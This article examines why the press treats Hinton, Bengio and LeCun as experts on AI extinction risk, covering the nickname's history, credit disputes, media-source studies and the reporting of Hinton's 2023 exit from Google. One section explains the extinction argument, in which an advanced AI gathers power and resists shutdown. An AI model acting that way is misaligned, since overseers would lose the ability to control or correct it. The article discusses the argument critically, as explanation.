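# The "godfathers of AI" as the press's experts on extinction risk

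## Who are the "godfathers of AI", and how did they get the name?

"Godfathers of AI" is the press's name for three computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, image recognition and machine translation. The singular, "godfather of AI", usually means Hinton. Since 2023 reporters have also asked the three whether advanced AI could kill everyone, a question unrelated to the prize. Hinton and Bengio think it might, while LeCun thinks the fear is misplaced. Whether they are a good choice of experts depends partly on what they did and did not do, and on how a nickname for one branch of AI research came to cover the whole field.

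### Deep learning and the three laureates

When AI research began in the 1950s, it had two rival schools. One held that reasoning was the core of intelligence, so programmers should write down symbols and the logical rules for manipulating them. The other wanted machines to learn, using the brain as a model. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton counts John von Neumann and Alan Turing among the few early believers in the brain-inspired approach. Both died young, and for decades most computer scientists thought the approach was a dead end.

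The brain-inspired school builds neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds them up and passes the result on. Hinton's example is a program that decides whether a photograph shows a bird. Units in the first layer respond to short edges between light and dark. Units in the next layer respond to edges that meet in a point, which might be a beak, or that form a rough circle, which might be an eye. In a higher layer, a unit responds when a possible beak and a possible eye are in the right places for a head. Nobody could set a billion weights by hand, so the computer learns them from examples. It makes a guess and compares it with the right answer. A procedure called backpropagation then works backward through the layers to calculate whether slightly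 increasing or decreasing each weight would shrink the error. The computer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with more examples. "Deep" learning means doing this with many layers. A large language model, the basis of a chatbot, is a deep network trained to predict what comes next in a text.

The Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the Turing Award, listed each man's contributions in its announcement of 27 March 2019 (ACM 2019). Hinton's entry includes a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, which showed that backpropagation lets a network learn its own internal representations of data (the beak and eye detectors in the bird example). It also includes the 2012 ImageNet contest, where he and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever almost halved the error rate for recognizing objects in photographs. LeCun developed the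 convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over an image, and in the late 1980s he was the first to train one on handwritten digits. Bengio published a paper in 2000 that represented words as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. His group later introduced a form of attention, which lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most at each step. Bengio's work on language is probably the closest to today's chatbots, which makes the later habit of reserving the title for Hinton a little odd.

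The three have known one another since the 1980s. In Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), LeCun recalls telling one of Hinton's collaborators at a workshop in France in 1985 that he was working on a kind of backpropagation. Hinton heard about this, sought LeCun out at a conference a few months later, and became an outside adviser on his thesis. Hinton recalled in the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton* that the thesis was in French and he could follow only the equations. LeCun then went to Toronto as Hinton's postdoctoral researcher. During that time he gave a talk at McGill University in Montreal, where Bengio, then a master's student, asked strikingly good questions. LeCun later hired Bengio at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, where they worked with colleagues on systems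 for reading handwritten checks.

Neural networks went out of favor again in the mid-1990s. In 2004 Hinton set up a program at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, that funded regular meetings where the three could share unpublished ideas within a small group. Hinton and LeCun both describe the program as decisive. The wider field accepted neural networks after the ImageNet result of 2012, and Hinton called the Turing Award an admission by computer scientists "that this stuff isn't crazy." So when a reporter contrasts Hinton's and LeCun's views on extinction, the disagreement is between a supervisor and his former postdoc, who spent much of their careers in the same small and embattled research community.

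### From "deep learning" to "AI"

Hinton had the nickname before the prize, though at first it usually referred to deep learning rather than AI as a whole. A University of Toronto release of March 2016 was headlined "Geoffrey Hinton: The Godfather of Deep Learning". When the London *Daily Telegraph* profiled him the following year, the university shared the profile, again called him the "godfather" of deep learning, and reported that the word left him "slightly embarrassed". Martin Ford's book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), includes Hinton, and its publisher, Packt, introduces him as "sometimes known as the Godfather of Deep Learning".

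ACM headed its 2019 Turing Award announcement "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution". Press coverage divided almost at once between "deep learning" and the broader "AI". A single Bloomberg story ran under two headlines: Bloomberg's *Three ‘Godfathers of Deep Learning’ Selected for Turing Award* matched the wording of the text, while BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian artificial intelligence 'godfathers' win Turing Award* (2019) broadened it. The Verge called the three "godfathers of AI" in both its headline and its text, though its story, which survives in a repost as ict.az's *‘Godfathers of AI’ honored with Turing Award, the Nobel Prize of computing* (2019), explained that the prize was for "the AI subfield of deep learning". Silicon Republic's *‘Nobel prize of computing’ reveals three winning fathers of AI revolution* (2019) dropped "deep learning" from ACM's phrase. Others kept the term, including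 Vanian (2019) in *Eye on A.I.— Celebrating the Godfathers of Deep Learning*. Reporters introduced the nickname with "often referred to", "sometimes called" or "otherwise known as", without attributing it to anyone in particular.

By 2023 the press was using the broad version of the name for Hinton alone. CBS News called him "Godfather of artificial intelligence" that March, in a headline preserved by the Lifeboat Foundation's *Godfather of artificial intelligence” weighs in on the past and potential* (2023). He left Google and became famous for his warnings several weeks later, so the name did not come from the warnings. In November the New Yorker published a long profile by Rothman (2023), *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*. Its headline used the definite article and did not mention deep learning. His university had also changed its wording by the time he won a Nobel Prize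 in 2024, as the University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world* shows.

In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), the podcaster Steven Bartlett asked Hinton why people call him the godfather of AI. Hinton answered that few people had believed neural networks could work. He said he had pushed the approach for about fifty years, and because so few good universities had groups working on it, the best young believers came to study with him. He did not say who coined the title. His explanation is modest, since he describes himself not as the inventor but as someone who kept an unpopular idea alive and brought up the next generation, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "godfather".

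Replacing "deep learning" with "AI" loses little in a story about current products. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told GeekWire in 2019 that research on vision and language was already "all deep learning, all the time", and large language models are deep networks too.

The wider title, though, is historically wrong. AI research was under way when Hinton was a small boy, and most of its early leaders belonged to the logical school. In their Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) themselves present the brain-inspired approach as one paradigm, with its own view of what intelligence is. The title also obscures an ongoing disagreement about whether deep learning is enough on its own. In 2019 the psychologist Gary Marcus was arguing that it would need help from older symbolic methods to reach human-level intelligence,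 and Hinton, speaking to BNN Bloomberg, compared this to using electric motors only to run the fuel injectors of a gasoline engine.

The change matters most for what the three seem to be experts in. ACM's list of their accomplishments covers how to make networks learn, including faster or from new kinds of data. It includes nothing about what a very capable system would do with its abilities, or how people could keep it under control. Replacing "godfather of deep learning" with "godfather of AI" removes a hint that their expertise is limited in this way.

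### The dispute over credit

Some researchers think that even the narrower title gives the three too much credit. The most persistent of them is Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. In 2019 the Honda Foundation gave Hinton its annual prize, and Honda said in its release that he had "created" technologies including the backpropagation algorithm. Schmidhuber replied in April 2020 with a 6,300-word critique. According to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), he listed six attributions that he considered false or misleading, and complained that Hinton's best-known papers left out essential earlier work.

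In 1970, Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method of which backpropagation is a special case. In 1974, Paul Werbos proposed using it to train neural networks, twelve years before the paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* (2022), Schmidhuber extended the complaint to the Turing Award itself and added earlier researchers, including Shun'ichi Amari, for work in 1967 and 1972, and Kunihiko Fukushima, whose layered vision network of around 1980 anticipated LeCun's.

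Hinton conceded most of this. "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," he wrote on Reddit. He explained that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had, and that he and his colleagues did not cite this earlier work in their 1986 paper because they did not know about it. He had already told Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence*, that "David Rumelhart came up with the basic idea of backpropagation". He does claim to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and he thinks this is what made it popular. He called it a rare case of an academic who feels he has received too much credit.

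The dispute resumed with the Nobel Prize. Stephen Grossberg, another veteran of neural network research, objected in *The Nobel Prizes in Physics to Hopfield and Hinton* that Amari, Werbos and David Parker had developed backpropagation before 1986. Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point*, saw the dispute as a sign of a problem with how society rewards innovation.

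Schmidhuber and Grossberg both have their own discoveries to defend, which is a reason for some caution about their tone. It is no reason to doubt the dates, which Hinton accepts. People still dispute how much credit someone deserves for showing that a known method works, and whether the 1986 omission was ever properly corrected. The exaggeration seems to have come mostly from people other than Hinton. ACM wrote that he had "demonstrated" what backpropagation could do, and a few months later Honda credited him with creating it. The shift from "deep learning" to "AI" was much the same. A news reader who concludes that Hinton invented AI is wrong about both the field and its central algorithm, which Hinton himself has said he didn't invent.

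### What the extinction argument is

The argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which others had made long before Hinton took it up, does not assume that the machine is malicious. Suppose developers build a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, and it pursues some goal. For almost any goal, the system will do better with more money, computing power and influence, and it will probably fail if somebody switches it off. So a system that plans well has reason to gather power and resist shutdown, even though nobody programmed it to do either. In Rothman's profile, Hinton says, "There’s a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control." If the goal makes no allowance for human survival, and people are in the way or are using something the system could use, then nothing in the goal counts against removing them, and by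 assumption the system plans better than they do. Any step in this argument could be wrong. Perhaps nobody will build such a system, or it will not pursue goals so single-mindedly. Perhaps engineers can make it reliably obedient, which is LeCun's view as Hinton described it to Bartlett. Hinton answers that nobody yet knows how to stop such systems from seeking control.

Misuse is a separate danger. Hinton told Bartlett that people misusing AI accounts for most of the risks and all of the short-term ones, and he gave cyberattacks, election manipulation and engineered viruses as examples. Some misuse could kill on an enormous scale, since he thinks a small cult with a few million dollars might be able to design a whole set of viruses. But misuse needs a different remedy, because the system already does what its user wants and making it more obedient wouldn't help. The extinction argument is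 about a system that no longer does what anyone wants, a problem that obedience would solve if engineers could guarantee it.

When they won the Turing Award, Hinton and Bengio were worried about misuse. They told BNN Bloomberg that they were especially concerned about weapons that could find and attack targets without human input, but both expected the benefits of deep learning to outweigh any harm. Hinton has since said that he was slow to recognize the danger of machines that surpass their makers, and that others had seen it twenty years earlier.

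## How often does the press quote the three, and why them?

Media researchers have counted whom reporters name in AI stories and found that a few people get most of the attention. In Canada, Bengio and Hinton were among them. But searches turn up no count of how often the three laureates have appeared in extinction stories since 2023, so there are only examples to support the claim that those stories in particular settled on them.

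### The habit before 2023

For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, four Oxford researchers looked in 2019 at which academics appear in AI news. In the team's earlier work on British coverage, about 17% of sources were academics and 33% were from industry. The researchers used Google Scholar, which counts how often papers are cited, to find the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. They then searched a news database for each name together with AI keywords, in 34 British and 80 American outlets, from September 1980 to September 2019.

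The ten most mentioned academics in Britain received 76.9% of all news mentions there, and the American ten received 70%. 61.7% of the British sample and 56% of the American one had no mentions, although these academics held more than half of the citations in each country. Reporters were not following the scientists' own ranking, since the ten most cited academics received 7.5% of the news mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the United States. Citations also made no detectable difference in the researchers' model of what predicts mentions.

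Academics with an industry affiliation made up 16% of the sample and had 18.3% of the citations, but they received 64.8% of the news mentions. The model estimated that they received 34.6 times as many mentions in Britain, and 20.6 times as many in the United States, as academics without one, but these figures are so uncertain that only the direction and rough size are reliable. Company press offices promote their researchers to reporters, which could explain the gap, but companies were also hiring academics who were already prominent.

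Women were 18 of the 300 academics, or 6%, and received 6.7% of the mentions. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) describes this as a bias against female experts. That seems wrong, or at least too simple, because women's share of mentions was slightly above their share of the sample, and being a woman was associated with about four times more mentions in the model of the American data. The British data fit the claim better, since ten women shared 1.4% of the mentions. Most of the imbalance, though, was already present in the list of highly cited academics.

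So reporters kept returning to a few academics, many of whom also had company jobs. We can't tell from these figures whether Hinton and Bengio benefited from this habit, because the sample covers British and American academics and both men worked at Canadian universities. LeCun was the kind of academic reporters favored, since he was both a professor at New York University and Facebook's chief AI scientist.

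The only count that includes all three comes from Canada. For *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues collected 7,244 articles about AI published between 2012 and 2021 in *La Presse*, *Le Devoir*, the *Globe and Mail*, the *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's*. They used software to pick out the names of people and organizations, then combined the counts for variants of each name. The table gives some of their totals. It includes the physicist Stephen Hawking, Jean-François Gagné, who founded the startup Element AI with Bengio, and Joëlle Pineau, a McGill professor who also helped run Facebook's AI lab in Montreal. The last column shows the number of articles as a share of the 7,244.

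| Name | Mentions | Articles | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 491 | 344 | 4.7% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 190 | 117 | 1.6% |
| Stephen Hawking | 71 | 63 | 0.9% |
| Jean-François Gagné | 65 | 32 | 0.4% |
| Joëlle Pineau | 48 | 30 | 0.4% |
| Yann LeCun | 24 | 15 | 0.2% |

The articles mentioned Bengio far more often than any other scientist. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, the team's English summary (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), adds that only a handful of politicians and technology executives, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, came up more often than the leading computer scientists. Still, fewer than 5% of the articles mentioned Bengio. The French report also quotes an earlier study that found him in 93% of *La Presse*'s AI articles. That figure is very hard to reconcile with 344 articles across five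 publications unless the earlier study used a much narrower selection.

Before 2023, the Canadian press mentioned Bengio far more often than Hinton and hardly mentioned LeCun. Geography probably explains much of this, since Bengio was more popular in the French-language papers and Hinton in the English-language ones, and LeCun had no Canadian base. The totals count mentions of names rather than quotations, and they cover every AI subject from health care to self-driving cars, so they don't show who spoke about extinction.

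Critics of AI appeared even less often. The papers named Hawking the most, but he had fewer mentions than the Terminator (79). Yves Gingras, a well-known historian and sociologist of science in Montreal, had eight.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles with AI as their central topic from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The articles ran from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Three graduate students coded each article by hand. People from companies appeared as sources in 155 articles, experts from outside companies in 134, and activists in eight.

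The articles' tone varied with their sources. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited no one with a stake or no one at all. Vicsek and her colleagues count university researchers as having a stake when they discuss their own inventions, which seems right and would often apply to the three laureates.

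Only a few of the 208 articles raised a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" was almost absent, so in the year before ChatGPT these three papers had hardly any extinction coverage for anyone to dominate. The topic was not new, though. A University of Nottingham blog post reports a database search that found more than 2,000 English-language news items on AI and existential risk since 2005, with a clear rise from about 2017.

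### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues found that news coverage of AI rose tenfold after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Coverage also centered more on experts and political leaders and linked AI more closely with danger. The team gathered 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after the launch. They used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it describes. For example, a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images counts as a "warning" with a speaker and a topic. They then compared how often each label appeared before and after the launch.

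Under these conditions, we would expect a few famous scientists to become the voices of AI risk, but the team did not count individual names, so we can't tell whether that happened. The articles they studied end on 31 May 2023, a month after Hinton left Google, so his warnings probably explain only part of the change.

Two later studies counted sources by occupation. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of the people mentioned, 61% worked in that industry and 3.5% came from civil society organizations. Barakat does not give the number of articles, so it's hard to judge how reliable the percentages are.

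If these figures are roughly right, the press may defer to the godfathers less than it seems to. By early 2024 Hinton had left Google and Bengio was at a university, so both belonged to the minority outside industry. Of the three laureates, only LeCun, at Meta (Facebook's parent company), belonged to the group that the *Times* quoted most. Barakat also noticed that the *Times* called company insiders simply "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and that it usually presented people from outside industry as skeptics or contrarians. A nickname like "godfather of AI" might protect a professor from this treatment, since it marks him as an insider wherever he works.

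Industry sources were less prominent in Germany. Lüders, Promies and colleagues, in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, analyzed articles about text-generating AI in ten German newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024 and found scientists and businesspeople in nearly equal numbers. They also sorted sources by expertise, separating the ability to explain how the technology works or study its effects from the practical skill to build it. Practical, business-related expertise was more common, and the team saw a shortage of independent assessments of what the systems do. The laureates are hard to place in this scheme. They have both kinds of expertise in neural networks, but neither kind amounts to having studied whether AI will escape human control.

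*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured how often the press covers existential risk, and so how much coverage experts on extinction could appear in. The study collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported harms or risks, summarize each harm and assign it to a category. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of these articles, compared with 50.6% for risks classed as societal, such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% for legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination.

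That comes to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of the AI articles the team began with. Even this may overstate the share about extinction, because the category includes loss of control leading to war or cyber conflict. The team also labeled 1,060 summaries by hand and found that the model had put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category. And the team could not collect most articles behind paywalls, so some of the most influential newspapers are probably underrepresented. I trust the ranking of the categories more than the exact percentages.

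The share varied moderately. It reached 9.0% in Europe and was lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks more than left-leaning ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%. The same three researchers found a related difference in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which covers 12,385 articles from six countries. In coverage of AI safety, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote more about systems that are unreliable or easy to trick. That study groups extinction with ordinary system failures, so it gives no separate share for extinction.

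The figures don't support the idea that extinction crowded out other AI news. If the three laureates dominate extinction coverage, they dominate a small part of AI coverage. That part can still include a great many stories, and readers may remember a warning of extinction better than an article about copyright.

### The missing count

None of these studies can show what fraction of extinction stories since 2023 name Hinton, Bengio or LeCun, how often all three appear together, or how they compare with executives such as Musk. A first estimate should not be difficult. Someone could search for the three names and a list of rivals in the roughly 1,180 articles that Allaham and colleagues labeled existential, then read a sample to separate people who gave an interview from people the reporter only mentioned. The paywalled papers would need a separate search.

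Until somebody does this, the evidence consists of examples, some of them very good. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* introduces its subject with Hinton's nickname, his Nobel Prize and his estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades. Hinton is the reason for the story, but the discussion comes from five less famous experts, three of whom answer no. The New Yorker profile differs in that Hinton is its subject.

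Examples like these show that journalists use Hinton as the face of extinction risk. They can't show how typical this is, because a search for stories about the godfathers of AI will find such stories even if they are rare. The evidence is also uneven across the three men. Hinton is plausibly among the people whom extinction stories name most. The claim that Bengio and LeCun come next, ahead of every executive and every longstanding risk thinker, is much stronger, and nobody seems to have tested it.

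### Why reporters return to the same people

The evidence on why reporters reuse experts at all is better, though it also predates ChatGPT. The Oxford team interviewed British technology journalists for the 2019 study, and the Canadian team interviewed 14 journalists in the summer of 2021, according to Blottiere (2023).

Deadlines came up repeatedly. Finding a new source takes time, and the person may say nothing usable, whereas someone who gave a good quote last month will probably give another. One British journalist told the Reuters Institute researchers that when reporters, especially in broadcasting, find somebody with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, they "stick to them for maybe too long". Some reporters at tabloids and online outlets also had traffic targets, which pushed them toward subjects that had drawn readers before.

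When reporters copy one another, the first reporter's choice of whom to quote spreads to other outlets. Journalists watch other outlets to avoid missing a popular story, and some admitted to reusing the quotes they found there. A tabloid technology reporter described rewriting other people's material as "bridging the line with stealing". A single interview with Hinton can therefore lead to many stories that quote him. Every count of mentions calls for caution, because a high total may reflect a few interviews and a lot of rewriting.

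The number of reporters on the subject is also small. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 AI articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years. When so few people write so much of the coverage, their personal contacts greatly affect who gets quoted.

Reporters also need a way to tell who is worth calling. Generalists with little background in the subject now do more of the reporting on science and technology, and they can't easily judge a computer scientist's work. Citations don't predict mentions, which suggests that reporters rely on other signals. Lüders and colleagues discuss Daniel Nölleke's research on how journalists choose experts. In that research, the qualities that count are mostly practical or superficial, such as reliability, prominence, attractiveness and a concise way of speaking, and expertise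 gets only a short mention.

A famous prize may help a scientist get quoted, because a reporter can establish the scientist's authority in two or three words that any editor will accept. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured how a prize affects press coverage. LeCun's 24 mentions in the Canadian press suggest that the Turing Award alone was not enough to bring frequent coverage, though most of the articles counted came out before he won it.

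The pattern is much older than AI. In *The Visible Scientists* (1977), Rae Goodell asked why the American press had made celebrities of a few scientists. She found that they tended to work on a subject already in the news, to be controversial, to speak well, and to have a colorful public image and a solid scientific reputation. Of these traits, only the reputation has much to do with whether a scientist is right. Hinton has that reputation, and his remark about fuel injectors shows that he is also good at quotable comparisons.

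The change of name from "deep learning" to "AI" gave reporters another reason to call these particular men. In March 2022 LeCun wrote on Twitter that he had never called his own work AI, a term he associated with the older symbolic methods. In his account, the public and the media became interested in deep learning around 2013 and started calling it AI. Dandurand and colleagues, who quote the exchange, think he gives the media too much credit. But once most readers took the two terms to mean the same thing, a reporter who wanted a senior AI expert would naturally call someone from the small group that had kept working on neural networks while they were out of favor.

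The Canadian journalists gave a simpler explanation. One asked who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it". Another admitted that even a reporter who is good at mathematics or data science finds it hard to stay critical when facing Bengio or someone like him, because AI remains a field for specialists. Bengio could be technical. A journalist who was the only reporter at his lectures at the Université de Montréal remembered him zooming in on the pixels of a photograph to explain how a computer tells a meaningless dot from a dog's hair. But in interviews the journalists found him good at explaining things to laypeople, and this made him both more useful and harder to challenge.

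Once reporters trust a source, they tend to ask about subjects outside the source's field. In 2020 Bengio gave interviews to promote a COVID-19 exposure app from Mila, his research institute in Montreal. In one of them he talked about persuading people to change their habits, the need for political leaders to get involved, and the staff a government would need to answer users' questions. These subjects had little to do with neural networks, and reporters went no further outside his field when they asked him a few years later whether machines might escape human control.

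Until 2023, the press's habit of quoting them had mostly helped AI. On 20 April that year, Dandurand and colleagues still objected that when reporters interview Bengio, Hinton and Pineau, "they advocate for the development and deployment of AI", although Bengio had already signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Less than two weeks later, Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Hinton had left Google and was warning of AI's dangers.

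## What happened when Hinton left Google, and how was it told?

More than a month before Metz's story, while he still worked for Google, Hinton said on American television that AI might wipe out humanity. The familiar version of events omits that interview and says that the man who created AI came to regret it and resigned so that he could warn the world. His warning was real, but he had several reasons for resigning, and reporters made his regret sound much firmer than he did.

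### Spring 2023

Brook Silva-Braga of CBS recorded the television interview on 1 March 2023 at the Vector Institute, an AI research center in Toronto, according to Lifeboat (2023), and CBS published it on 25 March. When Silva-Braga asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, Hinton laughed, put the chance somewhere between zero and 100 percent, and added, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He had just talked about what Vladimir Putin would do with autonomous weapons, and he then said he worried about a political system that needs everybody to be sensible. It's hard to tell from this whether he meant machines escaping control or people misusing them.

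Two groups published open letters about AI risk that spring, and Hinton signed neither. He told Metz he hadn't wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he gave CNN a different reason for not signing the letter that called for a pause. He said he didn't think the United States should stop when countries such as China would carry on. Both reasons may be true, but the second would have kept him from signing even if he had already left Google.

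Metz wrote on 1 May that Hinton had given Google notice "last month", which should mean April, though Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* puts it in March. On Thursday 27 April, Hinton spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company. He would not discuss the details of the call afterwards. Metz interviewed Hinton that week in his dining room in Toronto.

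The *New York Times* published Metz's article on Monday 1 May. Metz wrote that Hinton had quit "so he can freely speak out about the risks of A.I.", and described his journey from "groundbreaker to doomsayer". Extinction was a secondary subject. Hinton's immediate concern was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person could no longer tell what was true. He also worried about job losses, and only "down the road" about a threat to humanity.

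Hinton posted a correction on Twitter the same day. He thought Metz had implied that he left to criticize Google, but he wrote that he had left so he could discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported the correction the next day. Metz had not quite claimed that Hinton left to criticize Google, and had quoted him saying that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year. But Metz had also written that Hinton would not criticize Google until he had quit, so a reader could easily conclude that the criticism was about to begin.

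Within days, Hinton gave interviews to the BBC, *MIT Technology Review* and CNN. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. On CNN he called himself "just a scientist" who had suddenly realized this, and said he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". MIT Sloan reported that he told a conference on 3 May, "I'm sounding the alarm".

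Other outlets quickly rewrote the *Times* story, and some introduced mistakes. The Daily Star's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google* attributed a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" to Hinton. The phrase comes from the pause letter, which Hinton had declined to sign and which Metz had quoted a few paragraphs into his story. Smithsonian Magazine wrongly listed LeCun among the letter's signers.

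### What he made, and what he gave up

This is the repentant-creator narrative, which combines four claims: Hinton made AI, regrets it, gave something up and now warns the world.

Hinton helped to create deep learning, but reporters often credited him with more. CBS's *60 Minutes* opened its October 2023 profile by telling viewers that whether AI saves the world or ends it, "you have Geoffrey Hinton to thank" (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise*, 2023). In *The godfather of AI*, a profile for the *Spectator*, Lazarus (2023) credited him with designing "the very first chatbot" in 1986. That was a small network that learned to complete statements about family relationships and could not hold a conversation.

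Hinton's own account is more modest and explains why he is worried. When Scott Pelley of *60 Minutes* said that people had designed these systems, Hinton replied that he and his colleagues had designed only the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution. The algorithm then produces complicated networks from data, he said, and nobody understands exactly how they work. If he is right, creating the method gave him less insight into the finished systems than the word "creator" suggests.

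Hinton had been a vice president and engineering fellow at Google, a job Smithsonian Magazine describes as part-time. When Lazarus asked why he left, he called his reasons "complicated." He was 75, and technical work was getting harder because he had trouble remembering the fine details. He also wanted to say good things about Google, which would be more credible from outside. And he had noticed that he censored himself, as he thought anyone employed by an organization inevitably does. He put it most plainly to the BBC, in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*: "I'm 75, so it's time to retire."

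Wanting to speak freely was still a serious reason for leaving. Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, and said, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." But Fortune (2023) reported that he had resigned "specifically" to share his concerns, which leaves out his age and his wish to defend the company. Google said he had retired after ten years, according to the Associated Press's *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023).

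Hinton's own phrase, "blow the whistle", was a poor description of what he did. A whistleblower usually reveals something an employer has hidden, and often suffers for it. Hinton revealed no secrets, praised Google and left at an age when most people have already retired. Google had paid $44 million for the company he founded with two students, so he was wealthy enough not to need the salary. His critics included Meredith Whittaker and Timnit Gebru, who had both clashed with Google while they worked there.

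In the 1980s, Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which then funded most American AI research. That decision, also made on principle, was probably a bigger sacrifice than leaving Google. Metz mentions it, but it doesn't fit a story of late repentance, since Hinton already had scruples in middle age.

Leaving Google also brought Hinton a much larger audience. By the end of 2024, strangers were asking him for selfies, and a flight attendant had announced over the intercom that he was on board, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton*. It is wrong to call his departure a "sacrifice", though none of this makes him insincere.

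The easiest claim to confirm is that Hinton now warns about AI, but it is harder to tell what he recommended in 2023. He told Metz that companies should not "scale this up more" until they understood whether they could control it. The BBC quoted him as saying, "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff"; he expected the benefits to exceed the risks in the short term. He was not campaigning against AI, and may have meant that companies should stop building ever larger models but keep improving and using the existing ones. He also told Lazarus that there was no chance "whatsoever" of getting a pause, since China would not join one.

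### Does he regret it?

Nearly every report of Hinton's regret goes back to one sentence in which Metz paraphrases him: "A part of him, he said, now regrets his life's work." In the direct quotation that follows, Hinton says he consoles himself "with the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The paraphrase seems fair, because it attributes regret to only a part of him, and he doesn't sound entirely at peace when he consoles himself with what he calls an excuse.

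Lazarus met Hinton at his London home ten minutes after the *Times* announced the departure, and asked whether he regretted his life's work. "I don't really have regrets," Hinton said. He repeated the excuse and added that, until very recently, the benefits had looked great and certain while the risks had looked distant and uncertain. He said the choice might look unfortunate in hindsight but was "a wise decision at the time".

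Some other outlets reported the regret without the qualification. The BBC wrote that he had announced his resignation "saying he now regretted his work". IBTimes UK's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google and warns us all* wrote that he "now regrets his life's work". Ricker's story in The Verge, *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google with regrets and fears*, and the newsletter item *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* both put the regret in their headlines, although the newsletter's text kept "part of him". Popular Science kept those words in its subheading, and Smithsonian Magazine wrote that he "partly" regretted the work.

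*Fortune* had the most misleading headline, on a story by Prakash (2023), *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. According to the headline, Hinton "regrets his life's work because" it is difficult to keep bad actors from misusing AI. Metz had quoted Hinton on bad actors in a separate passage, not as an explanation of any regret, so the headline's "because" added a reason that Metz had not given. Prakash also quoted the "normal excuse" line after the remark about bad actors, reversing the order in the *Times*.

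Hinton continued to give much the same answer, telling *60 Minutes* that he had no regrets, given AI's potential for good. In the same year, *TIME* stated as fact that his interviews had explained "his regrets over helping bring that technology into existence".

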